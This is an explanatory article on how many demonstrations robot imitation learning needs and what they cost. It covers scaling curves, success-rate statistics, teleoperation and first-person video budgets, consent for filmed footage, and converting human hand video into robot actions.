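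### Tolerance and speed

A factory robot may never meet a new room, but it may have to fit a part into a hole with very little play. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, measured what this costs in data, using simulated arms that learned mostly from scripted experts. For a fixed success rate, they found that the number of demonstrations N follows

$$\log N = \frac{m}{P - c} + n$$

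where P is the tolerance in millimetres, m and n are constants fitted to the task, and c is the finest tolerance the whole system could reach with unlimited data. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit and N explodes.

For putting a square peg in a square hole, c was 2.35 mm. The fitted constants give the following numbers. (The coefficients in the paper are consistent with one another only if the logarithms are to base 2, so the table assumes that.)

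| Clearance around the peg | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 | 2,300 |
| 7 mm | 710 | 12,000 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 | 300,000 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 | 28 million |

Xu and colleagues trained on datasets of sizes such as 200 and 2,000, so the largest entries are extrapolations far beyond the data and mainly show how steep the curve is. The exact formula is less certain than the general warning, because each line in the fit rests on just five tolerances, with one training run for each combination of tolerance and data size. They also did not test the law on a physical robot.

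I think the most useful finding here is that c can change. Removing the camera on the robot's wrist raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 mm. Replacing the expert lowered it to 1.27 mm, even though the new expert was worse at the task. The original script made two small corrective movements at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. The replacement pushed straight in and succeeded about half the time, but Xu and colleagues kept only its successes. These were easier to copy, because repeated corrections make imitation harder in the same way as hidden pauses. An engineer who is stuck near c should check the cameras and the demonstrations before ordering more data.

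An extra camera doesn't always help, though. In *RoboManipBaselines*, Murooka, Motoda and colleagues (2025) used a wrist camera alongside a front camera on eight simulated tasks, and average success fell from 45% with the front camera alone to about 27%, perhaps because the wrist view changes so much as the arm moves.

Speed can matter as much as tolerance. Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, had a simulated humanoid pick up a parcel, turn it and slide it into a receptacle. A scripted expert demonstrated the handling at speeds between half and double the normal one. A policy that predicts chunks of actions then learned from 50, 100 or all 297 successful demonstrations:

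| Demonstrations | Success at normal speed | Success at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 297 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| The expert itself | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Someone who tested only at normal speed would conclude that 297 demonstrations were plenty. At double speed, which the demonstrations also covered, six times as much data made little difference. Most of the failures at that speed came from a parcel that ended up crooked in the receptacle.

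Even the perfect score was partly due to luck. Enwerem and colleagues trained two more policies on the same 297 demonstrations, changing only the random numbers the network started from, and these succeeded 70% and 62% of the time at normal speed.

### Running a pilot and fitting the curve

A pilot can test several data sizes using one large set of demonstrations. Lin and colleagues recorded such a set and trained policies on portions of it, with each larger portion containing the smaller ones. They used more training steps for the larger portions so that every policy had time to converge. Their demonstrators started each recording with the gripper at a different height and angle, because otherwise the policy worked only from certain starting positions.

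If a policy's failures could have several causes, such as lighting, clutter or table texture, the pilot can compare them. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) proposes a separate curve for each factor that predicts the gain from extra data on that factor. The next recordings then go to the factor with the largest predicted gain.

The fit itself is simple. Let X be the number of environment-object pairs and Y the gap between the score and a perfect 1. A power law Y = βX^α becomes a straight line after taking logarithms:

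$$\log Y = \log \beta + \alpha \log X$$

These are the results of Lin and colleagues for the mouse task:

| Pairs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Gap | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

An ordinary straight-line fit gives α = −0.68 and β = 1.26, so each doubling of the number of pairs removes about 38% of the remaining gap. Extending the line gives a forecast of 1,191 pairs for a score of 0.99. Lin and colleagues published this forecast and left it for others to test.

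That forecast depends heavily on which points from the experiment are fitted. If the pilot had stopped at 16 pairs, the same calculation would have given about 9,800 pairs. Fitting only the last three points gives about 175. Shorter extrapolations are safer but can still be far off. The fit to the first five points predicts that a score of 0.9 needs about 106 pairs, but 32 were enough. It seems sensible to extend a curve by no more than one or two doublings, record that many pairs, and then fit again.

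The straight line also assumes that the gap can shrink to zero. Lin and colleagues considered adding a floor to the formula but judged six points too few to estimate it. If there is a floor at 0.05, no number of pairs will reach 0.99.

### Curves that flatten or dip

Real curves flatten, but at very different levels and data sizes. *AM-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated tasks for flying robots with arms, includes some tasks that were nearly solved with ten demonstrations and others on which performance never improved. The other three rows below come from *FOMI* (2026), *HiFi-UMI* (2026) and *FetchMan* (2026). *FOMI* and *HiFi-UMI* both adapted a pretrained robot model with recordings from hand-held devices. In *FetchMan*, a simulated humanoid learned from a script to walk to an object and lift it.

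| Task | Demonstrations | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door (*AM-Bench*) | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 97, 100, 100, 100 |
| Press a button (*AM-Bench*) | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 33, 63, 87, 87 |
| Pull a lever (*AM-Bench*) | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 37, 77, 53, 50 |
| Assemble a frame (*AM-Bench*) | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Contact-rich tasks, average (*FOMI*) | 25, 50, 100 per task | 42, 59, 78 |
| Manipulation with a real arm (*HiFi-UMI*) | 400, 800, 1,600, 3,200, 6,400 | 37.5, 65, 70, 85, 82.5 |
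| Walk, grasp and lift (*FetchMan*) | 5,000, 50,000, 150,000 | 40, 67, 67 |

The row of zeros is a reason to run a pilot, because it doesn't show how many demonstrations the frame would need, or whether any number would be enough. *FetchMan* attributes its plateau to the scripted demonstrator and moves on to reinforcement learning instead of more imitation. A curve measured with one recording method also does not carry over to another. In *FOMI*, 25 teleoperated demonstrations per task reached 70.5%, compared with 42% from 25 hand-held ones.

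Success rates can also fall as demonstrations are added. Murooka and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for three kinds of policy on three simulated tasks, with five training runs each, and in many cases success did not rise steadily. They suggest that a small set was already enough and that larger sets added more varied movements, which are harder to copy. That may be right, but results also varied widely between training runs. On a cable-routing task, one policy averaged 73% success with a standard deviation of 32 points between runs. With that much variation, some dips will occur by chance, so it makes sense to retrain before attributing a dip to the data.

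### How few written examples a language model needs

Language models can learn some things from very few written demonstrations, because pretraining has already supplied most of what a good answer requires. In the best-known result, from 2023, Zhou and colleagues got a capable assistant by fine-tuning a model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) links this to the hypothesis that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining, while later training mostly teaches format. It also describes a 2024 finding by Raghavendra and colleagues that limits the claim. Style and format stopped improving after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with more.

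Work from 2026 generally finds that the first examples produce most of the improvement. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports successes with as few as ten examples in extreme settings and concludes that the quality and structure of the examples matter more than their number. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), which tests how well models extract shared and conflicting information, training on a tenth of the data produced a large improvement, and using more than a quarter added only modest gains.

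A team with a small set of demonstrations may also get more out of it by training longer. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of training updates on long worked solutions, going over a small set many times worked better than going over a larger set fewer times.

A thousand demonstrations are not enough for every task. *SWE-Master* (2026) trained a model to fix software problems over many rounds of tool use, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.2% with no demonstrations to 57.8% with 60,000. Improvement began to slow only after about 48,000. Like the robot that has to work in new rooms, such an agent meets situations that a handful of examples cannot cover. Developers also often get long worked solutions from stronger models, so these results show how many examples a learner needs but don't show that people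 could afford to write them.

### Counting successes

The easiest test of a cloned policy is its validation loss, the average difference between its actions and the expert's on demonstrations held back from training. However, a policy with a lower loss can perform worse on the robot. Lin and colleagues compared two methods of adapting their image network for the pouring task. The method with the lower loss, 0.0049 against 0.006, scored 0.72 on the robot, while the other scored 0.90. In other experiments the loss tracked the score closely, but they found no way to tell beforehand when it would, and used it only to spot policies with obvious faults. The loss also cannot reveal drift, because it is measured only on the expert's own runs.

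So someone has to run the policy and count. Suppose it succeeds in 25 of 28 trials, or 89%. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% Wilson interval, a range computed so that it contains the true success rate in about 95% of such experiments:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, 0.893, n is 28, and z is 1.96, the value that goes with 95%. The numerator's first part is 0.893 + 0.069 = 0.961, the part after the ± is 0.134, and the denominator is 1.137. The interval runs from 0.728 to 0.963, or about 73% to 96%. (The simpler textbook formula, without the z² terms, gives an upper end above 100%.)

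Many robotics papers use fewer trials than that. The table in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) shows that 9 successes in 10 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 60% to 98%, and even 10 out of 10 only shows that the true rate is probably above 72%. With 90 successes in 100, the interval narrows to 83–94%. Showing high reliability takes many trials, because the lower end of the interval passes 90% only after 35 consecutive successes and 99% only after 381.

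Checking whether the last batch of demonstrations helped means comparing two policies, which takes even more trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that detecting the difference between success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 80% of the time takes about 356 trials of each policy. A pilot with 20 trials at each number of demonstrations can show that the success rate is rising steeply, but it can't establish that the rate has stopped rising.

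These formulas assume independent trials. If success depends mainly on the kitchen, 28 runs in four kitchens provide little more evidence than four runs would. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point about objects, that support for a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the tester tried. If a team will train a product repeatedly, the test should also include several training runs, since the parcel policies ranged from 62% to 100% on identical data.

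Testers can get by with fewer trials if they grade partial progress, as Lin and colleagues did, instead of recording only success or failure. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a case in which a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took only 18 with graded scores. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines graded scores with sequential testing, in which the tester checks the evidence as it comes in and stops once it is strong enough. The stopping rule has to be set in advance, because someone who keeps checking an ordinary 95% interval and stops at the first good result will declare success too often.

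## Working out what human demonstrations cost

Once a pilot study has shown how many demonstrations are needed, multiplying that number by the time each one takes and by an hourly wage gives the cost of recording them. The 1,600 demonstrations that Lin and colleagues recommend for a simple task in unfamiliar places would take about 21 hours of an operator's time. The total cost can easily be ten times higher, mostly because of expenses that arise while nobody is recording.

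### The parts of the bill

The cost C of N usable demonstrations, recorded at S different sites, is roughly

$$C = F + S\,k\,w\,m + \frac{N}{y}\,(k\,w\,t + q)$$

F is the money spent before recording starts, mainly on the robot, cameras and controls. The number of people who have to be present is k, and the hourly pay for each, including overheads, is w. Reaching a site and setting up there takes m hours. Each recording takes t hours, including the *reset* (putting the objects back for the next attempt). Checking, labelling and converting one recording costs q. The yield y is the share of recordings that pass inspection.

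Reuse can lower both F and N. A team that will need its robot again can charge only part of the robot's price to the present task, and a team that finds suitable existing recordings has fewer to make. Existing recordings still need work, though. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which describes a robot model and its training data, took 74,604 episodes from DROID, the large public dataset mentioned in the previous section. Its team filtered out failures and long pauses, then rewrote the episodes' language instructions. DROID also uses only one type of robot arm, so its recorded actions are much less useful to someone with a different robot.

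### How long one demonstration takes

*Real2Sem2Real* (Strong, Dhawan and colleagues, 2026) reports about 48 seconds per teleoperated demonstration, including resets, on tasks such as placing a mug on a coffee machine. Recording 150 took about two hours. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports 38 teleoperated episodes per person-hour. Its sessions needed two people, so each pair produced 76 episodes an hour, or one every 47 seconds, which is almost the same speed. Comparing published rates therefore requires checking whether they count the second person.

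Less than half of those 47 seconds ends up as training data. Lee and colleagues got 14 minutes of footage per person-hour, which works out at 22 seconds per episode.

Harder tasks take much longer to demonstrate. In *Sim-and-Human Co-training for Data-Efficient and Scene-Generalizable Bimanual Manipulation* (Fang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), two hours of data collection yielded 40 teleoperated episodes of a two-armed robot stacking bowls, an average of three minutes each.

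Moving the robot slows collection even more. In *Scaling Robot Supervision to Hundreds of Hours with RoboTurk* (2019), 54 people drove three fixed arms over the internet and recorded 111 hours in one week, about two hours per person. DROID's 50 collectors recorded 350 hours in a year, only seven hours each. Most of them presumably had other work, and they were spread over 13 institutions, according to *The Matrix* (2024), which reused the data to train a video generator. But the dataset's own paper, *DROID* (2024), also says that every session started with moving the robot to a new scene. An average scene yielded about 135 successful episodes, or 37 minutes of recording. Roughly 16,000 other attempts, 17% of the total, failed.

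RoboTurk's fixed arms produced hours much faster, but in very few places.

### Costs that come before the first demonstration

Teleoperation costs grow in proportion to the hours recorded, because someone has to drive the robot through every demonstration. If 150 demonstrations take two hours, 1,500 take twenty. Practice makes operators a little faster, but one person still can't drive ten arms at once.

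Machine-made demonstrations have a different cost structure. Strong and colleagues filmed a person doing the task once and had a computer turn the video into simulated robot demonstrations with varied objects. Filming and scanning took about a minute, and the computer then needed some 25 minutes to prepare. After that, each new demonstration took 3.6 seconds. In seconds, N demonstrations take

$$48N \ \text{by teleoperation}, \qquad 1{,}560 + 3.6N \ \text{by machine.}$$

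The two are equal at about 35 demonstrations, and beyond that the machine is faster.

This comparison overstates the machine's advantage, because a policy learns less from a generated demonstration than from a teleoperated one. On the coffee-machine task, a policy needed 1,320 generated demonstrations to match the best policy trained on teleoperated ones, which used at most 150. Generating 1,320 takes about an hour and three quarters and teleoperating 150 takes two hours, so the elapsed time for equal performance is nearly the same. But the machine cuts human work from two hours to about a minute.

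### Robots that stand idle

Hardware for simple arms has become much cheaper. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues described ALOHA, a two-armed teleoperation station that cost just under $20,000 and that many laboratories copied. *MolmoAct2* reports a cost of under $6,000 for its own two-armed station. Humanoids cost far more. The Chinese manufacturer Leju sold its humanoids for an average of 308,100 yuan (around $45,000) in 2025, according to insidecm's July 2026 newsletter analysis, *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*.

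How much that price adds to each hour of data depends on how busy the robot is. The newsletter estimated daily output per robot for AgiBot, which runs a large data-collection centre in China. A reporter who visited in 2025 saw one station record about 200 clips in a day. Clips in AgiBot's published dataset average 10.7 seconds, so that would be about 36 minutes of data. But an AgiBot executive said the whole building had produced about a million clips in nine months. Spread over a hundred robots, that is under seven minutes per robot per day.

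| Cost per usable hour, in yuan | Busy station | Average robot |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' pay | 265–416 | 1,431–2,244 |
| Robot, written off over three years | 473 | 2,555 |
| Total | about 740–890 | about 3,990–4,800 |

Buyers pay 500 to 1,000 yuan (roughly $75 to $150) for such an hour, so the centres may be selling at a loss, according to the newsletter. The right-hand column is probably too high, because it includes a paid operator for every robot all day, even when the robot is broken or waiting for a new scene, and combines AgiBot's output with the price of another company's humanoid. Still, a robot loses value whether or not anyone uses it, and even at the busy station it costs more than its operator.

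### A budget for 1,600 demonstrations

Suppose a team wants 50 usable demonstrations at each of 32 sites, recorded with a teleoperated arm. The budget below uses the 48-second rate, two people per session, DROID's failure rate and a $6,000 station bought for this job alone. It also includes time for one person to watch every recording once afterwards. Pay of $30 an hour, including overheads, and two hours per site for travel, setting up and packing are assumptions without a published source.

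| Item | Calculation | Person-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable demonstrations | 1,600 × 48 s × 2 people | 43 | $1,280 |
| Failed attempts | 337 × 48 s × 2 people | 9 | $270 |
| Moving between sites | 32 × 2 h × 2 people | 128 | $3,840 |
| Checking | 1,937 × 22 s | 12 | $360 |
| Station | | | $6,000 |
| Total | | 192 | $11,750 |

Each usable demonstration costs a little over $7. Multiplying 21 operator-hours by $30 an hour would have given $640 for the whole set, which is 18 times too low.

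The station is the largest item only because its full price is charged to one task. If five similar tasks share it, each task's share falls to $1,200 and moving becomes more than half of the bill. The two hours per site for moving are a guess, but moving takes longer than recording whenever it takes more than about 48 minutes per site. Strong and colleagues needed 30 minutes just to set up their robot, so a journey of more than about 18 minutes would exceed that threshold, and moving will nearly always take longer than recording. A team can save the most by recording several tasks on each visit.

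Recording takes longer than moving when the task is slow. At three minutes per attempt, the rate for the two-armed bowl stacking, recording the same 1,937 attempts takes 97 hours instead of 26, while moving takes 64 hours.

Collecting demonstrations without a robot reduces both of the big costs. Xu Huazhe, a roboticist at Tsinghua University quoted in Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026), says the main obstacles to teleoperation include the unit cost of the hardware and the difficulty of getting bulky equipment into homes. Lin and colleagues' four collectors used hand-held grippers to gather demonstrations for two tasks in one afternoon. If the afternoon lasted five hours, each task's set of 1,600 demonstrations took about 10 person-hours, including travel between sites, which must have been close together.

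### Written answers and recorded screens

Written demonstrations need no robot, resets or travel, so nearly all of the cost is the writer's time. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned the model on answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. Most prompts called for everyday writing, such as summaries, stories and replies to questions.

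As models improved, developers needed demonstrators who knew more than the models did, and such people are expensive. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. At that rate, a thousand two-hour demonstrations would cost $300,000, about 25 times the robot budget above. Having people write the 60,000 worked software fixes used to train *SWE-Master* would cost $6 million, assuming an hour each at $100 an hour. At such prices, it makes sense that developers often get demonstrations from stronger models instead.

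Agents that operate a computer need a different kind of recording, which pairs what was on the screen with each click and keystroke. For *OpenCUA*, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a tool that logs all of this in the background on a person's own computer, and used it to record about 22,600 tasks. People can do their ordinary work while recording, so each demonstration can take little extra time. The recordings are harder to check, though, because a screen also shows colleagues' messages and customers' details. Finished work can be hard to check for the same reason. In January 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real documents from past jobs for testing agents, and was leaving it to them to remove anything confidential.

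### The trade in first-person video

Demand for cheaper robotics demonstrations has created a large market for *egocentric video*, filmed by a camera on the head or chest of someone working with their own hands. Lee and colleagues recorded 214 egocentric episodes per person-hour, compared with 38 by teleoperation. Egocentric recording needed only one person, and people work faster with their own hands than through a robot. The equipment can be as simple as a phone on a headband. Fang and colleagues spent under $500 on a fixed camera and a headset that tracks the hands.

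Companies are already collecting far more video of people doing tasks than anyone has collected through teleoperation. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the largest open dataset of robots doing tasks at 3,500 hours. Yang's *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* reports that in April 2026 the Californian company Micro1 had about 4,000 people filming household chores in 71 countries and received more than 160,000 hours of video a month. At that rate, it receives 3,500 hours in less than a day. Each person films about 40 hours a month, which is consistent with the company's minimum of ten hours a week. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports a claim by Memories.ai, a San Francisco start-up, that its network recorded over a million hours in its first month. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours of video in two years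 from up to 600,000 people.

JD.com's plan appears in 易 (2026), *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* ("For 10 yuan an hour, she sells herself to robots"), an investigation by a Chinese reporter who also tried the work. The rental platform Mifeng advertised 45 yuan an hour but paid 20, plus bonuses for long days, and only for footage that passed review. Half an hour of chores such as wiping tables produced a little over 20 minutes of accepted footage and earned less than 10 yuan. Renting the camera cost 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 otherwise, so at the basic rate the first hour or two of accepted footage each day only covered the rental.

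Pay elsewhere varies widely. Gao Bo, whom Rest of World interviewed, films her chores for six hours a day. In Indonesia, workers earn at most $187 a month for five to six hours a day, according to the head of a company that recruits them, quoted in The Business Times' *Why the robot data gold rush is on borrowed time*. That is about $1.50 an hour, assuming 22 working days a month.

| Who films | Pay per hour | Reported by |
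|---|---|---|
| Garment workers in China, during their normal shift | 10 yuan ($1.50) on top of wages | 易 |
| Workers in Indonesia, during their normal shift | about $1.50 on top of wages | The Business Times |
| Gao Bo, at home in China | 20 yuan ($3) | Rest of World |
| Mifeng's users | 20–45 yuan ($3–7) per accepted hour, minus rental | 易 |
| Contractors in various regions | $5–20 | Yang |

Buyers cannot use everything that people film, and estimates of the usable share range from 95% to 8%. Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* reports the highest figure, which comes from JD.com itself. The founder of Objectways, a labelling company, told Yang that about half of what contractors submit is usable. Albert Causo of the Singaporean firm Hand Plus Robotics told The Business Times that an hour of raw footage may contain five useful minutes or less. These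 people are probably counting different things. A clip can pass a platform's check for lighting and visible hands and still teach a robot nothing new. 易 distinguishes between the hours recorded, the hours the platform accepts and the hours the client accepts. When a client sends footage back, the supplier has already paid for the work.

The share of footage that is usable affects the cost more than the advertised price does. Manish Agarwal, whose company Humyn Labs sells such data, told The Business Times that the price of raw footage had fallen within a year from between $6 and $10 an hour to $2 or $3. At the lower price, a usable hour costs $4 to $6 if half the footage is usable, and $24 to $36 if only five minutes of each hour are.

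Before even usable footage is ready for training, someone has to trim it, label the actions, remove identifying details and often reconstruct the position of the hands in three dimensions. An Nvidia director told Shao that people still need to review the labels when hands move subtly or objects are partly hidden. One widely repeated estimate is that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to film and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* took this estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, which got it from one unnamed industry expert, so the evidence is thin. The estimate also seems to conflict with 易's report that an hour recorded without a robot usually sells for 100 to 300 yuan. Both can be right if the cheaper hours are mostly unprepared, and Agarwal does say that laboratories buy imperfect footage at a discount and process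 it themselves.

Lee and colleagues give a firmer idea of the gap, at least in machine time. Their method turns a video of a person into a video of a robot with matching actions, and a 15-second clip takes nearly 12 minutes on one H100, a high-end AI processor. For 1,600 clips, filming would take 7.5 person-hours and conversion about 310 processor-hours. The conversion models also had to learn from robot data first, including 805 episodes that the team teleoperated, which adds another 21 person-hours at their rate. Filming takes little human time per demonstration but, like simulation, requires a fixed amount of work at the start. These figures don't measure whether filming teaches a robot as well as teleoperation does.

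Buyers pay for variety as well as hours. Michael Cho, whose company Frodobots makes cameras for this work, told The Business Times that a worker on an assembly line provides little new information after a few days. Wages in the United States can be three times those in India or Vietnam, but some of Objectways' customers pay extra for footage from American homes because they expect to sell their first robots there. Buyers who order footage to their own specification may also demand exclusive rights, according to EconoTimes, and then the supplier has to recover the whole cost from one sale.

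### The people in the picture

In the garment factory that 易 describes, nearly everyone soon wore a camera. The workers knew about the extra 10 yuan, but many did not know where the videos went or what they were for. Consent given without that knowledge is weak, particularly when an employer asks and coworkers have already agreed.

People who film themselves at home have more control. *AoE* (2026) describes a phone app that lets wearers cut out sensitive moments and uploads only the clips they have approved. MyRobin, the Indonesian recruiter, tells its workers to avoid faces and to switch the camera off during breaks. But these measures depend on the wearer, and a head camera also films people who never signed anything, such as the co-workers and passers-by Shao mentions. Understanding AI reports that in May 2026 a start-up called Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free, with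 cameras under the brims of the cleaners' caps. The tenant who booked the cleaning has agreed to the filming, but a flatmate or visitor may not have.

Consent is also hard to withdraw once footage has been sold. A founding member of BergLabs, which checks the quality of such videos, told The Business Times that buyers worry sellers will pass the same data to others despite exclusive contracts. Someone who wants a recording of their kitchen deleted may then be unable to find out who has copies. A team that records in 32 borrowed rooms should therefore get written permission from everyone who lives or works there before the visit, and include the time this takes in the cost of each site.

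## Using video of people in place of robot demonstrations

Filming people is cheap, but behavioural cloning needs robot actions, and the footage contains none. It shows a human hand, which looks different from a gripper and bends and moves differently. Software therefore has to estimate the actions a robot would have taken, and the learner copies these estimates as if they were an expert's actions.

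### Turning a hand into a gripper

Most systems first work out how the head-mounted camera moved, so that they can separate the hand's movement from the head's. A second program estimates where the wrist, knuckles and fingertips are in each frame, usually about 20 points per hand. Engineers convert these points into robot actions and *pretrain* a network on this large and varied set to teach it general skills. They then adapt the network to a particular robot using far fewer real robot demonstrations, a step they call post-training.

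Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *EasyMimic*, describe a simple conversion for a two-fingered gripper:

- For the gripper's position, they take the point midway between a thumb joint and the base knuckle of the index finger. This point is closer to the object than the wrist is, and steadier than the fingertips.
- For its orientation, they fit a plane through the joints of the index finger and one thumb joint. The line perpendicular to the plane gives one axis, and the direction of the index finger gives another.
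- For its opening g, they measure the distance d between the tips of the thumb and index finger:

$$g = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{d - d_{\min}}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

d_min and d_max are the fingertip distances that count as fully closed and fully open, and "clip" sets the result to 0 for distances below d_min and to 1 for distances above d_max. If closed is 2 cm and open is 10 cm, fingertips 4 cm apart correspond to a gripper that is a quarter open. The action at each step is the position, orientation and opening at the next step, in the robot's coordinates instead of the camera's.

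Zhang and colleagues also recoloured the hands at random in the training images so the network would not rely on skin. On four tabletop tasks, a robot trained on 20 teleoperated demonstrations per task averaged 0.51 out of 1. Adding 100 videos per task raised the average to 0.88, though with only ten trials of each task.

The gripper opening is the least certain part of the conversion. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found it hard to judge how open a hand is while it holds something. They took only the hand's path from the video and had the network learn from robot recordings when to close the gripper.

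Robot hands with many joints need more detail from the video. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a robot hand with 22 movable joints and computed the joint angles that best matched the tracked points without exceeding the hand's limits. It also tested two simpler conversions. When the video supplied only wrist movements, the robot often gripped tools too weakly or closed its hand too early. Predicting fingertip positions worked better on some tasks, but small errors could produce implausible finger poses.

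Lee and colleagues reverse the order by converting the human video into robot video before estimating any actions. A network trained on teleoperated recordings then estimates the joint movements between frames one second apart. When the researchers replayed the estimated actions from 66 episodes in a simulated copy of the scene, the robot completed the task in 69.7% of episodes, compared with 34.8% for actions converted directly from the person's hand movements. Most of the difference arose during grasping, because the directly converted actions brought the robot's hand near the object but often failed to hold it.

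### Five thousand hours of each

In *HumanScale*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison of human video with robot recordings. They built two pretraining sets of 5,000 hours each. One contained first-person video from many kinds of places, with actions estimated from the hands. The other pooled recordings from several kinds of robot, with exact actions. They trained a network of the same design on each set. This network, a *world-action model*, predicts upcoming video frames as well as actions. Both versions then had the same post-training on 1,500 robot trajectories (recorded runs), 100 for each of 15 tasks.

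The test measured how closely each version predicted a robot's actions in recordings it had not trained on. The "seen" tasks were the 15 from post-training, and the "unseen" tasks were 25 others.

| Pretraining | Loss on seen tasks | Loss on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 5,000 hours of robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
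| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

The first row is calculated from percentages in the paper. The 24% lower loss reported in the abstract is for pretraining on human video compared with no pretraining. Compared with robot pretraining, the loss was about 20% lower on unseen tasks but only 6% lower on seen ones.

On unseen tasks, training on 100 hours of human video worked better than training on 5,000 hours of robot recordings. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the video's greater variety, since robot recordings mostly come from a limited set of laboratory setups. Human video also contains more attempts, about 45,000 trajectories per 100 hours compared with 8,000 for robot recordings. That can't be the whole explanation, because at that rate the 5,000 hours of robot recordings held some 400,000 trajectories, nine times as many as the 100 hours of video.

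The comparison may have favoured the video. Ma and colleagues made sure the robot pretraining tasks did not overlap with the test tasks, but they describe no such check for the video, so some of the people in it may well have been doing the "unseen" tasks. For someone planning a robot, this is an advantage of video, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the network can handle something entirely new.

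As the amount of video grew, the loss fell roughly along a log-linear curve:

$$L = a - b\,\ln D$$

D is the number of hours, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Under this formula, each doubling of the data lowers the loss on unseen tasks by the same amount, about 0.0005. Going from 100 to 5,000 hours lowered it by 0.0030, so a further 0.0030 would take another fifty-fold increase, to 250,000 hours.

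Ma and colleagues also tested a physical two-armed robot on three tasks: placing a cup on a coaster, sorting fruit and vegetables, and stamping. The policy pretrained on human video succeeded in 92.5% of trials with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, compared with 40% and 0% without pretraining. The tasks themselves were familiar, which made this a much easier test than new tasks would have been. They report no physical trials of the policy pretrained on robot recordings, so the claim that human video can beat robot data rests on prediction loss. The pouring experiments described earlier showed that a policy with a lower loss can still do worse on a robot.

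The result matters because so much more video exists. These are some of the public datasets that Ma and colleagues list:

| Dataset | Hours | Content |
|---|---|---|
| EgoDex | 829 | People at tabletops, filmed with a headset that tracks hands |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | Daily life of 931 camera wearers |
| EgoScale | 20,854 | Pooled first-person video with converted hand motion |
| Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Work of 14,228 people, mostly in factories |
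| HumanNet | 1,000,000 | Web video, over 800,000 hours of it first-person |
| DROID | 350 | Teleoperated arms in 564 scenes |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2,000–3,000 | 60 pooled robot datasets |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | A fleet of 100 robots |
| Being-H0.5 | about 35,000 | Pooled robot data, some of it simulated |

Ma and colleagues used less than 1% of HumanNet's first-person video, 5,000 hours that they chose for variety. Their result may not hold for 5,000 hours chosen at random.

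### What more video improves

Zheng and colleagues, who work mainly at Nvidia, pretrained on four times as much video, 20,854 hours. To measure the effect of scale, they trained separate models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours and post-trained each one directly on teleoperated demonstrations, 100 for most tasks. The five tasks included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

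They too found a log-linear curve, L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D, which fitted their five data sizes almost perfectly. D is presumably in thousands of hours, although they define it as hours, because the formula would otherwise give a negative loss beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The loss would then fall from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range they tested. This loss measures how well the network predicts people's hand movements, whereas Ma and colleagues measured the prediction of robot actions, so the two curves can't be compared directly.

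*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, November 2026), a smaller experiment, found much weaker gains. It kept the robot data fixed and varied the amount of human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. Errors in predicting the robot's wrist position fell by 10% to 20%, but errors in wrist rotation and fingertip pose did not fall consistently. In simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of network and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. With 240 trials per result, either gain alone could be due to chance.

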